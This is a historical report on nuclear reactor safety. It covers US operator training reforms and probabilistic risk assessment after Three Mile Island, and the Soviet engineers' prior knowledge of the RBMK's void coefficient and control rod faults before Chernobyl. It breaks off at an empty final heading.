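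The NRC approved of this arrangement enough that in 1985 it issued a policy statement endorsing accreditation instead of writing its own rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had asked for binding requirements, which a policy statement did not provide. The NRC's 1993 rule required the systematic approach to training for nine kinds of staff, including maintenance technicians and chemists. The NRC still accepts accreditation as meeting the rule, so the industry does most of the detailed checking.

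| Reform | Basis | When it reached the plants |
|---|---|---|
| Shift technical adviser | NRC requirement of 1979 | On shift by January 1980, fully trained by January 1981 |
| Higher pass marks | NRC letter of March 1980 | New candidates from 1980 |
| Symptom-based procedures | NRC requirements of November 1980 and December 1982 | During the 1980s, with faults remaining in 1988 |
| Control-room reviews and safety displays | NRC requirements of December 1982, with a schedule for each plant | Some displays still inadequate in 1989 |
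| Plant-specific simulators | Act of 1982 and NRC rule of 1987 | Deadline of May 1991 |
| Systematic approach to training | Act of 1982, NRC policy of 1985 and rule of 1993 | Binding from November 1993 |

Companies added the adviser quickly because they could hire or reassign people within months. Simulators took longer because they were large and custom-built, and some companies had to put up a building to house one.

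### Did crews perform better?

Nobody ran a controlled comparison, and so much else changed after 1979 that accident statistics cannot isolate the effect of training. Evidence from individual events is mixed.

On 9 June 1985 Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, lost all the water supply to its steam generators, the heat exchangers that normally remove heat from the reactor circuit. One crew member had made matters worse by pressing the wrong pair of buttons. A relief valve then failed to close properly, as at Three Mile Island, but this time a control-room operator shut the valve behind it as a precaution. Other operators ran through the plant to restart the pumps by hand and had water flowing again in about twelve minutes.

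The NRC's investigators gave much of the credit to the crew's training and knowledge of the plant. But the new procedure called for a drastic step, cooling the core by injecting water and deliberately letting it escape through the relief valve. The shift supervisor held off because this would have spilled radioactive water inside the containment building and put the plant out of service for a long time. His gamble on the pumps worked, but it also showed that operators may not follow a clear instruction when doing so is very expensive.

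Peach Bottom is less encouraging, since its crews mishandled the control rods six months after the Academy opened.

The best test of how crews respond to misleading instruments came from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. In 2006 it tested fourteen licensed crews in simulated accidents as part of a study of methods for predicting human error. In one scenario, water leaked from the reactor circuit into a steam generator. Thirteen of the crews found and isolated the leak within the study's limit of 20 minutes. When a broken steam pipe hid the usual signs, only seven did so within 25 minutes.

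The researchers also tested the crews with a relief valve that had not fully closed. Seven crews had an indicator showing that it was open, and all of them ordered the valve behind it shut within five minutes. The other seven had an indicator that wrongly showed it closed, and none did so in that time. The leak was small and five minutes is a short limit, so this does not mean those crews would have let the core melt. But decades of better training had evidently not made people good at doubting an indicator. This is a strong argument for procedures that keep the core covered while the crew are still wrong about the cause.

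Critics of the reforms say, largely correctly, that crews still train mainly for accidents that someone has foreseen. An instructor can combine faults in new ways, but the simulator cannot produce an effect that its model leaves out, which was the problem in Lynchburg. Symptom-based procedures cover a wider range of accidents because operators can use them without first identifying the accident, but they still depend on working instruments and some usable equipment.

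In the 1990s, American utilities added severe accident management guidelines, which help staff choose what to do once the fuel has begun to melt. Every American plant had them by the end of 1998, but they were voluntary, and the NRC did not examine crews on them as it did on the emergency procedures. Guidelines of this kind also depend on staff being able to read at least some of their instruments, and in 2011 the crews at Fukushima Daiichi lost most of theirs when the power failed.

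## Probabilistic risk assessment before and after Three Mile Island

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a plant would have a severe accident, how the accident would unfold and what its consequences would be. It can reveal a danger before any plant has had the accident, and regulators can use it to pick out the few event reports that matter among thousands. The first full PRA, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to risk than the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied designers. The NRC had done little with that finding by 1979, when a small leak and the operators' confusion about it led to the destruction of the reactor at Three Mile Island.

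### The list of design accidents

In the 1950s and 1960s nobody could calculate the chance of a reactor accident with any confidence, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) required a plant to survive a fixed list of accidents. According to *WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC (Bartel, 2016), engineers used their judgment to decide which events were "credible", and designers then had to show that the plant could cope with each one. These design-basis accidents came to include a major break in the cooling circuit, a control rod shooting out of the core and the failure of a main pump. Designers could ignore a meteor strike because it was possible but not credible. In 1956 the chairman of the AEC's outside experts told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment" (Walker and Wellock).

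A fixed list of accidents is easy to design and inspect against, and the generous safety margins that come with it also protect against some accidents not on the list. But the list treats likely and very unlikely accidents in much the same way, and it leaves a good deal out. In 1971 the AEC decided that the worst accidents, known as Class 9, were too improbable to consider in environmental reviews. Denton notes that the AEC based this conclusion on general safety considerations rather than a detailed study of the risk.

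Analysts doing a PRA ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one event, such as a failed pump, and branches forward wherever equipment or a person might succeed or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as "no water from either backup pump", and works backward through everything that could cause it. If both pumps have to fail, the analyst multiplies their failure probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If either of two faults would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small.

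The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all accident sequences that end in core damage, expressed as accidents per reactor per year. Simply multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components can underestimate the risk, because a common-cause (or common-mode) failure, like the one at Browns Ferry, can disable several components at once.

### A small worked example

Suppose a reactor loses its feedwater, the water supply to its steam circuit, once a year. Each time, the relief valve opens, and one time in a hundred it sticks open. One crew in a hundred then fails to recognise the leak before the core is damaged. These numbers are invented, and a real event tree has many more branches.

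| What happens after feedwater is lost | Calculation | Times per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closes normally | 1 × 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Valve sticks, crew recognise the leak | 1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Valve sticks, crew fail to recognise it | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Only the last path damages the core, so this tree adds 0.0001 per year to the core damage frequency, or one accident in 10,000 years of operation. A country with a hundred such reactors would average one such accident a century. It would also have about one stuck valve a year, which the crew would nearly always deal with.

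Now suppose that an electrical fault causes one in ten stuck valves, and that the same fault makes the control panel show the valve as closed, which misleads half of all crews. The chance that a crew misses a stuck valve rises from 0.01 to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.059. The core damage frequency rises to 0.00059, and the country has an accident every 17 years on average.

The first answer was about six times too low, even though the valve sticks no more often than before. An analyst could have correctly measured both the valve's failure rate and the crews' performance in ordinary leaks, and still have been wrong to multiply them. At Three Mile Island the connection between the stuck valve and the crew's error was even closer, because the panel light was misleading every time the valve stuck.

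### Early attempts

Government advisers first relied on distance to protect the public. In the late 1940s, a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people a minimum distance from a reactor, which in miles was 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. The rule required 5 miles for a 250-megawatt reactor making plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, and would require about 17 for a modern reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. It was too strict even for the Hanford site, which was huge and isolated.

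In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric, which ran Hanford, suggested breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and estimating the probability of each. The company gave up trying to produce realistic figures after eight months. Bartel reports that its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and that its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields.

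The AEC tried again in 1965, while updating an older study of how much harm an accident could do. The new results were worse because reactors had grown, and the AEC hoped that low probabilities would put them in context. Its contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure means one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC realised that the contractor had not dealt properly with common causes, and it did not publish the update.

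Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the update in 1970. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 its technical adviser Stephen Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead it. By then engineers on the Minuteman missile programme had shown how to use fault trees on a complicated machine. Hanauer still wondered, according to an article from the American Nuclear Society, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

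### The Reactor Safety Study

More than 50 people worked on the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. They analysed two reactors in detail, one at Surry in Virginia and one at Peach Bottom, which INPO later gave its worst grade. The final report, published in October 1975, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. This was more often than most experts had expected, but the study also found that most meltdowns would do less harm than people feared.

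The ranking of accidents was more useful than the estimate of total risk. Large pipe breaks, which had dominated the design of emergency cooling systems, contributed relatively little to the risk. Small leaks, human error and a complete loss of electrical power contributed more. Rasmussen's team also traced much of the risk at pressurized-water reactors to a problem with certain check valves, which plants with that design had dealt with by 1978.

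The AEC and the NRC mostly used the study to reassure the public. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. When the NRC published the final report, it claimed in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and put the risk of death for someone living near a plant at one in five billion a year. Many of the numbers in the study were expert guesses, unlike poker odds, which can be calculated exactly.

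### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC asked seven experts to examine the study. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led the group, which included both critics and defenders of Rasmussen's work. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, September 1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees and urged the NRC to use them more. The group could not say whether the study's estimated probability of core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated margin of error, a factor of five, was too small.

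Lewis and his colleagues most harshly criticized a common-cause calculation. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail, and had evidence that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². As an upper limit, the team assumed that when one rod fails, there is a 1% chance that all of them do, which gives 10⁻⁶. The team then took the geometric mean of these two numbers, 10⁻⁹. Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

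The reviewers preferred a simpler estimate by the NRC's staff. The scram system at a German reactor of American design had failed during a test, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of order when a plant needed it was roughly 6 in 100,000. That was four to five times higher than the figure in the Reactor Safety Study, a substantial error but much smaller than one might expect from the argument over averages.

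Lewis and his colleagues also complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not properly reflect the most valuable part of the study, its findings on small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances such as a loss of feedwater). The NRC received this criticism six months before a loss of feedwater, a small leak and human error combined at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had analysed the problem and the NRC had the report, but the warning did not get past the fifth of the six steps.

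### January to March 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, the NRC's secretary, Chilk (1979), told the staff to send the criticism to everyone known to have received the study. The *New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support. A few days later, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* described the news as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power.

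The NRC had rejected much less than the headlines suggested, and in the same statement it supported wider use of PRA in its decisions. But Wellock (2011), the NRC's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that "PRA was dead. For two months." He cites Tom Murley, later the head of reactor regulation, who remembered the decision as having a chilling effect on the staff. Both accounts can be true, since staff may avoid a method that has just embarrassed their agency even if official policy supports it. They also had little to give up, because Denton's December 1978 survey of the study's use had found only a few cases in which it played a substantive part in licensing.

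The accident on 28 March made the study look much better. Wellock reports that the commissions investigating the accident called for wider use of risk assessment, and that by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered PRA important to licensing, inspections and the design of new reactors. The NRC's research office also received money and attention for studies of human reliability, fires and earthquakes, which were among the gaps Lewis's group had found.

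The study had not predicted the accident in detail. Surry, the pressurized-water reactor that Rasmussen's team analysed, was a Westinghouse design with different steam generators from those at Three Mile Island. Bartel points out that the team's analysis included no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed. But the team was right about the type of accident, and that the containment building would probably hold. If the NRC had taken the ranking seriously in 1975, it would have had good reason to examine small leaks and how crews respond to them. Doing so might have uncovered the problem with the pressurizer level.

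### Scoring precursors

Lewis's group had also recommended using the method on precursors as they occurred. The NRC began doing so in 1979 with its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, which they published in 1982. This was the kind of systematic assessment that GAO had found missing in January 1979.

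The programme scores an event by its conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. In the invented example, a stuck valve that the crew noticed would score 0.01 if ordinary wear caused it, but 0.5 if the electrical fault did, because half of all crews would then have missed it. The two events might look identical in a brief report, with a stuck valve, an alert crew and no damage, but the second is fifty times more serious.

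Scoring an event this way keeps analysts from being too easily reassured by a good outcome, as Westinghouse's analysts were after Beznau. A precursor analyst would have had to ask how often another crew, seeing the same misleading water level, would fail to close off the leak.

When inspectors find a fault that has not yet caused an event, analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it was present. The NRC classifies the fault as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Analysts calculated that the corrosion workers found at Davis-Besse in 2002 had raised the chance by about six in a thousand.

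If the risk model leaves out a type of accident, an event that comes close to causing one may receive a low score or none at all. The analysis also takes time, so scores are better for deciding which lessons deserve lasting attention than for sending urgent alerts.

### From studies to regulation

The industry first used PRA largely to argue against new rules. Between 1981 and 1984 it ran a research programme on severe accidents and concluded that they were extremely unlikely and would release less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated. The NRC decided in 1985 that existing plants did not need sweeping new requirements, but it wanted each operator to look for weaknesses in its own plants.

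In November 1988 the NRC asked operators to do this for every plant, under its Individual Plant Examinations programme. Differences between plants can greatly affect risk. Lewis and colleagues had noted, for instance, that the boiling-water reactor in the 1975 study had an automatic trip for its recirculation pumps, which many other reactors lacked, and that this made core melt after a failed scram ten times less likely. The NRC eventually received 75 studies covering 108 reactors, and operators proposed hundreds of improvements. In 1991 it extended the programme to fires, earthquakes, floods and high winds, but allowed simpler methods for these.

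The NRC also commissioned NUREG-1150, a successor to the Reactor Safety Study that covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. The final version, published in December 1990, drew on some 15 years of additional data and research and showed the uncertainties much more openly. According to Bartel, the results were similar to those of 1975 but suggested that the plants were somewhat safer.

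In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA in all its regulatory work, "to the extent supported by the state of the art". PRA was to complement the list of accidents that plants must be designed for, so a plant with a very low calculated risk still has to withstand a large pipe break. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed", meaning the calculation is one part of the decision.

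Under guidance issued in 1998, the NRC will normally consider an operator's proposed change to its plant or procedures if the change would raise the core damage frequency by less than one in a million a year. It may consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 a year if the plant's total frequency is below about one in 10,000. The operator must also show that safety margins and backup systems remain adequate. Since 2000 the NRC has used similar thresholds to grade inspection findings by colour, from green for the least serious to red for the most.

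Two rules from 2004 go further. One lets operators relax special requirements for safety equipment found to matter little, provided they give more attention to ordinary equipment found to matter a lot. The other gives plants an alternative, partly risk-based set of fire-protection requirements. Change has still been slow. In 1975 Rasmussen's team identified a complete loss of power as a serious danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. A 2012 proposal to reorganise all NRC regulation around managing risk had led to no policy action by 2016.

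### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody can prove that a list of accident sequences is complete. Lewis's group accepted this but argued that analysts only have to show that they have left out no major ones. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could show this for a machine as complicated as a reactor. Robert Budnitz, another member, disagreed about 40 years later, saying that the Reactor Safety Study had missed no important sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Budnitz later helped run the NRC's research, so he is not a neutral judge. His claim is also easier to defend for broad types of accident, such as small leaks, than for the particular way the crew at Three Mile Island turned a leak into a meltdown.

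Early studies paid little attention to hazards from outside the reactor's own systems. Lewis's group did not believe the 1975 conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, especially after the Browns Ferry fire. A fire or flood can disable equipment that the fault trees treat as independent, and a very large flood may be too rare to appear in local records. The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 was such a hazard.

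A critique on the website of the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) adds that the plants' studies ignored used fuel in storage pools, and that the NRC required calculations without setting minimum standards for them. The second complaint was strong in the 1990s, when operators could choose quite different assumptions and then compare their results as if they meant the same thing. It weakened after 2004, when the NRC issued guidance on judging whether a PRA is good enough to support a decision.

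Human error is hard to include in a risk assessment because people do not fail at a fixed rate. In the Halden tests, crews' success in handling the open relief valve depended on whether their indicator was correct, so an average failure rate would not have described either the crews with a correct indicator or those with a faulty one. Crews can also do better than models predict. At Browns Ferry in 1975 they improvised a way to keep the reactor covered with water, and Lewis's group thought that Rasmussen's team had probably given too little credit for this kind of improvisation.

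A precise figure can also hide a crude assumption. Four relief valves failed at Browns Ferry five and a half hours into the fire because the compressed air that worked them ran out. Rasmussen's team treated the failures as random and used a standard formula to calculate a 63% chance that the valves would have failed even earlier. As Lewis's group pointed out, the same formula would give a car that had just run out of petrol after 250 miles about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on its next tank.

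Defenders of PRA mostly concede that the totals are uncertain but argue that the ranking of accidents is more reliable. If an analyst overestimates the reliability of all the pumps by a factor of three, the total may be badly wrong, but accidents that depend on pumps in the same way will stay in roughly the same order. Comparisons of a plant before and after a change are also more reliable, because many of the errors cancel out. Events from 1975 to 1979 support the defenders, since the NRC withdrew its support for the total but the ranking pointed to the right kind of accident.

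The same mistakes can also distort rankings. A sequence missing from the analysis has no rank, and a neglected common cause can make a dangerous sequence look trivial, as in the worked example. These mistakes matter most when an operator uses a PRA to justify doing less. Ranking a weakness too high wastes some money, but ranking it too low may lead the operator to stop inspecting the equipment that would have revealed the mistake.

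## What Soviet engineers knew about the RBMK before Chernobyl

By the end of 1983, Soviet engineers had measured both design faults that destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl in April 1986. An RBMK could gain power as its cooling water turned to steam, and its control rods could briefly speed up the chain reaction when the crew inserted them to stop it. The reactor's designers wrote to Chernobyl's director about the rods in February 1984, but they had not corrected the fault by the time of the accident.

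Most of the evidence comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group that is usually called INSAG-7. It includes two Soviet reports from 1991. A commission under N. A. Shteynberg wrote one for the state committee that supervised nuclear safety. A working group under A. A. Abagyan, which included the heads of the two institutes that developed the RBMK, wrote the other. The supervisors and designers each had reasons to shift the blame, but the two reports agree about both faults.

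### Steam that fed the reaction

In most Western reactors, water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium. If the water boils away, the chain reaction weakens. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the water's main effect on the reaction is to absorb some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction can speed up, which makes more heat and more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and a reactor that behaves like this has a positive void coefficient.

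The size of the effect matters because a reactor is controllable only when its chain reaction depends on late neutrons, as it normally does. Fission releases nearly all its neutrons at once, but well under 1% of them, a fraction written β, appear seconds later. If reactivity, the tendency of the reaction to grow, rises by more than β, the reaction can grow without these late neutrons, and power can multiply many times within seconds.

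In a new RBMK, with fresh fuel and extra neutron absorbers in the core, losing all the water would have lowered reactivity by about 2β. As the fuel aged and the staff removed the absorbers, the effect reversed, and losing the water would eventually have added 4 to 5β. The designers accepted this because it let them get more energy from each load of fuel. Measurements at the first RBMK, at Leningrad, showed the change from 1973 onwards. Yet the design documents still gave a negative void coefficient, and the accident analysis assumed that an RBMK that lost all its coolant would shut itself down. Calculations in 1980 showed that its power would rise uncontrollably instead.

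The void coefficient also depended on how many control rods were in the core. With fewer rods, steam increased the reaction rate more strongly. Crews measured rod insertion by the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of fully inserted rods that would absorb as many neutrons as all the partly inserted ones together.

### Rods that sped it up

Each control rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below it. When the crew raised the rod, the graphite took the absorbing section's place and kept water out. This made the rod more effective when it was lowered again, because the absorbing section replaced graphite, which absorbs very few neutrons, instead of water, which absorbs more.

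The core was 7 metres high and the graphite displacer 4.5 metres long. With the rod fully raised, the displacer hung in the middle of the core, with about 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, and the reaction there sped up until the absorbing section arrived. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the lower column of water. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

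A few rods doing this made little difference, but the core was so large that its upper and lower halves could behave almost like separate reactors. If nearly all the rods started from the top, they could shut down the upper half while the reaction in the lower half ran out of control. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of 30 rods, an emergency shutdown quickly reduced reactivity by a large amount. With 15 rods, it reduced reactivity by less than β in the first six seconds. With seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

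The operating procedures required crews to shut the reactor down immediately if the margin fell to 15 rods. A crew that noticed the low margin late and then followed the procedure would have used the shutdown system when it was most dangerous.

The designers introduced the fault during development. Their 1965 draft had absorbers and displacers 7 metres long, the full height of the core, but they later shortened both.

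### The night of 26 April 1986

The crew at Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine spinning down could keep some of the pumps running after a loss of outside power. The plant should have done this test before the unit went into commercial operation in December 1983. On the afternoon of 25 April, the grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to delay the test, and the reactor ran at half power until 23:10. After the reduction in power, xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel.

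At 00:28, while the crew were switching between control systems, the power fell almost to zero. They then raised it to 200 megawatts of heat, well short of the planned 700, by pulling out most of the remaining rods to make up for the xenon. By 01:22:30 the margin was about eight rods. INSAG thought the crew probably did not know this. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to work through its measurements.

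The test began at 01:23:04, and four of the eight main pumps began to slow. The water entering the core was only a few degrees below boiling. At 01:23:40 a control-room operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, he did so on the foreman's instructions. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why, since the instruments showed no reason for a shutdown. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast. The overheated fuel broke up and burst the channels around it, and the pressure jammed the rods about halfway down. By 01:24 the crew had logged severe shocks.

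### Leningrad, 1975

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed at Leningrad's first reactor and released radioactive material. As at Chernobyl later, the crew had been running with a margin well below 15 rods. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the channel. But the following May the ministry that had designed the reactor set up a commission to review RBMK safety, and its work suggests that the engineers knew this explanation was inadequate. The commission called for urgent studies of the effects of a sharp increase in steam in the core. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional shutdown system that would act faster than the steam's effect. The designers installed one only after Chernobyl.

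Some changes followed the accident. In 1976 the authorities decided to use slightly richer fuel and add automatic control of local power, both of which made the reactor more stable. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they also added the limits on the margin to the operating rules. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants understood these limits as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, which was a secondary purpose.

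The Leningrad warning therefore stopped at the third of the six steps, although Chernobyl's crews did receive the rule setting a minimum of 15 rods. They were not told about the accident that explained it, so they had good reason to think the rule was meant to keep operation smooth and that a good crew could use its judgement in applying it. On the morning of 25 April 1986, they ran the reactor below the limit for several hours without harm.

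### Chernobyl Unit 1, 1982

In September 1982 a fuel channel ruptured in Chernobyl's first reactor and contaminated land near the plant. Files that Ukraine's security service declassified in 2021 show that the authorities concealed the release. The service said they did so to prevent panic and "provocative rumours".

INSAG counted the event, like the one at Leningrad, as a sign of major weaknesses in the RBMK. It resembled the 1986 accident less than Leningrad did, but a burst channel was dangerous in this design because it could suddenly fill part of the core with steam and start a power surge. The space around the core could also withstand the steam from only about two channels bursting at once. If more failed, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear out the remaining channels, as happened in 1986.

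The secrecy clearly kept the news from people who lived nearby, but it is less clear how much engineers at other plants learned. INSAG concluded that the 1975 and 1982 accidents led to very limited changes in design or operation at most, so the information had little effect even where engineers received it.

### The rod measurements of 1983

In November and December 1983, engineers starting up two new reactors, Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4, lowered control rods from their highest position and measured an increase in reactivity. They proposed limiting how far crews could withdraw the rods and redesigning the rods to remove the lower column of water.

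The Kurchatov Institute took the result seriously. In a letter of 23 December 1983, it wrote that an ordinary loss of one turbine could reduce the margin and distort the power, so that an emergency shutdown might add reactivity. It added, "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations."

The designers' letter of 2 February 1984, available in translation on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, was calmer in tone. Y. M. Cherkashov, deputy head of the design institute, reported that 24 emergency rods moving together had at first added 0.03β of reactivity, or 3% of the amount at which control is lost. He stressed that this happened only when rods started from the very top and power was concentrated low in the core. He said nobody had ever seen it when all the rods dropped together, including those already partly inserted. He called it "a known phenomenon" and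 wrote that decisions about it had already been made.

This was accurate as far as the measurements went, but in every full shutdown the engineers had observed, enough rods were already partly inserted to hide the effect. Cherkashov had no test of the dangerous case, a shutdown with nearly all the rods at the top. The phrase "known phenomenon" probably also made the letter easier to set aside. The description was true, since the institute had proposed one remedy as early as February 1977, inserting some short rods from below during an emergency shutdown. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never got this modification.

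In a letter to the directors of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants, among others, Cherkashov proposed that crews fully withdraw no more than 150 control rods and keep the rest at least half a metre into the core. He also suggested longer-term changes, such as lengthening the joint between absorber and displacer, or even shortening the core by a metre.

Shteynberg's commission found that even the proposed limit would not have been enough. Of the 211 rods, 24 entered from below, so the rule could have left as few as 37 of the others partly inserted. At half a metre each, these would total 18.5 metres of rod, less than three full lengths of the core. The commission itself estimated that a crew could have obeyed the proposed limit with a margin of only three to five rods, far below the 15 already required.

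In any case, nobody imposed it. Cherkashov had promised an addition to the operating instructions, but it never came. The plants could not easily have written one themselves, because they needed the agreement of the chief designer, the scientific manager and the supervisory body for any important decision.

The common claim that Soviet plants did not hear about earlier warnings is true of Leningrad but only partly true of the control rods. The 1984 warning about the rods did reach the plants. Chernobyl's director was on the mailing list, and some of the measurements came from his own plant. But the people who received the warning did not grasp how serious it was, and nobody changed the procedures.

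### Why the warnings led to so little

A 1966 government decree divided responsibility for the RBMK between two ministries. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, was in charge of the design and the science, and the Ministry of Power was in charge of operation. Below them, a chief designer, a scientific manager and a general designer of the plant were each responsible for one part of the work. Shteynberg's commission concluded that nobody had full responsibility for safety. INSAG blamed poor communication between the organisations that ran different plants for the failure to explain the Leningrad accident to Chernobyl's staff. Operators in many countries later founded WANO to improve this communication.

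The reactor's military background affected both how engineers thought about safety and how much they said. A. K. Kalugin, a Kurchatov Institute specialist, wrote in 1990 that years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced people that good instructions were enough to guarantee safety. Engineers who believe this will be less inclined to spend money on an automatic system. They should then have explained the instructions carefully, but secrecy made that harder. Cherkashov addressed several recipients of his letter only by post-box number, a common Soviet way of hiding the identity of a military or nuclear organisation.

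Pressure to produce electricity had the same effect. When planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl, the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic figures, but its equipment was the easiest to get. The ministries first chose a gas-cooled reactor, then switched to the RBMK in June 1969. The historian Sonja Schmid argues in *Producing Power* (2015) that the RBMK was a more reasonable choice than it now looks, given what Soviet industry could build. Her argument is convincing for the original choice, since the RBMK needed no giant pressure vessel, but it is a much weaker justification for leaving the control rods unchanged after 1983.

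The designers also took the demand for electricity into account in the safety system. They wrote that a rapid full shutdown after every emergency signal was unacceptable where a plant supplied a large share of the grid's electricity, so in most emergencies the system lowered the reactor's power in a controlled way instead. Bonuses and penalties for plant staff also favoured meeting the production plan.

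Until 1984 the committee supervising nuclear safety was a division of the ministry that designed the reactor, so it was in no position to object to the design. Designers had to list every departure from the safety regulations and get it authorised. For Chernobyl Unit 4 they listed none, and the supervisors approved the plant in 1975. Shteynberg's commission later found violations of nine articles of those regulations. In December 1984 a government council approved proposals to bring older RBMKs partly into line with the rules, but the experts who drafted the proposals ignored some of the reactor characteristics that mattered most in the 1986 accident.

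In February 1979, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov warned the Communist Party's Central Committee about poor construction work on Chernobyl's second unit. According to files released in 2021, the leadership in Moscow heard in 1983 that Chernobyl was among the most dangerous nuclear plants in the country. These reports reached people who could order changes, but not engineers at other plants. They also contain little about the control rods, and an official who read about poor construction would not have learned of the flaw in the reactor's physics.

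The engineers did not know how bad the combination could be. Soviet computers were badly out of date, and three-dimensional models of the RBMK became available only shortly before the accident. Shteynberg's commission thought that the designers knew about the faults but had never worked out their consequences or realised that they could cause a disaster. This is the fairest reading of the evidence, but it is still a serious charge, because the Kurchatov Institute had asked for an analysis of those consequences in 1983.

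### The account given in Vienna

The Soviet government took more than two days to announce the accident. It agreed to explain it at an IAEA meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986, where its delegation told foreign experts that the prime cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the plant's staff. The delegation acknowledged the positive void coefficient but did not mention the fault in the control rods.

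Officials in Moscow had known about the rods for months. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director, A. P. Aleksandrov, blaming the design of the core and rods rather than the staff, and on 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. By the end of the month, a group of experts from the Ministry of Power had also called the rod design fundamentally faulty. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government science council, which attributed the accident to staff errors. At about the same time, the authorities announced changes to the other RBMKs to correct the fault, including keeping nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres into the core. They did not mention the fault in the account they prepared for Vienna.

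INSAG had little time to check what it heard. The meeting ended on 29 August, and the covering note submitting the group's report to member governments, in the IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986), is dated 24 September. In that report, known as INSAG-1, the group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another. It warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

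Foreign analysts soon put the Soviet figures into their own models and found that the steam effect alone could not easily produce the surge of power described in Vienna. They looked for another source of reactivity and proposed the control rods. The Soviet account was misleading, but the delegation had supplied the detailed data on the core that made this analysis possible. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987.

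INSAG-7, published in November 1992, gave more weight to the reactor's design and withdrew several accusations against the crew. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps at once. The chief engineer had authorised the disconnection of the emergency cooling system, as he was entitled to do. The crew had followed procedure when they blocked the signal that would have shut down the reactor as the turbine stopped. INSAG-1 had claimed that this signal would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 said the signal might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, because it would have inserted the control rods.

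### What remains in dispute

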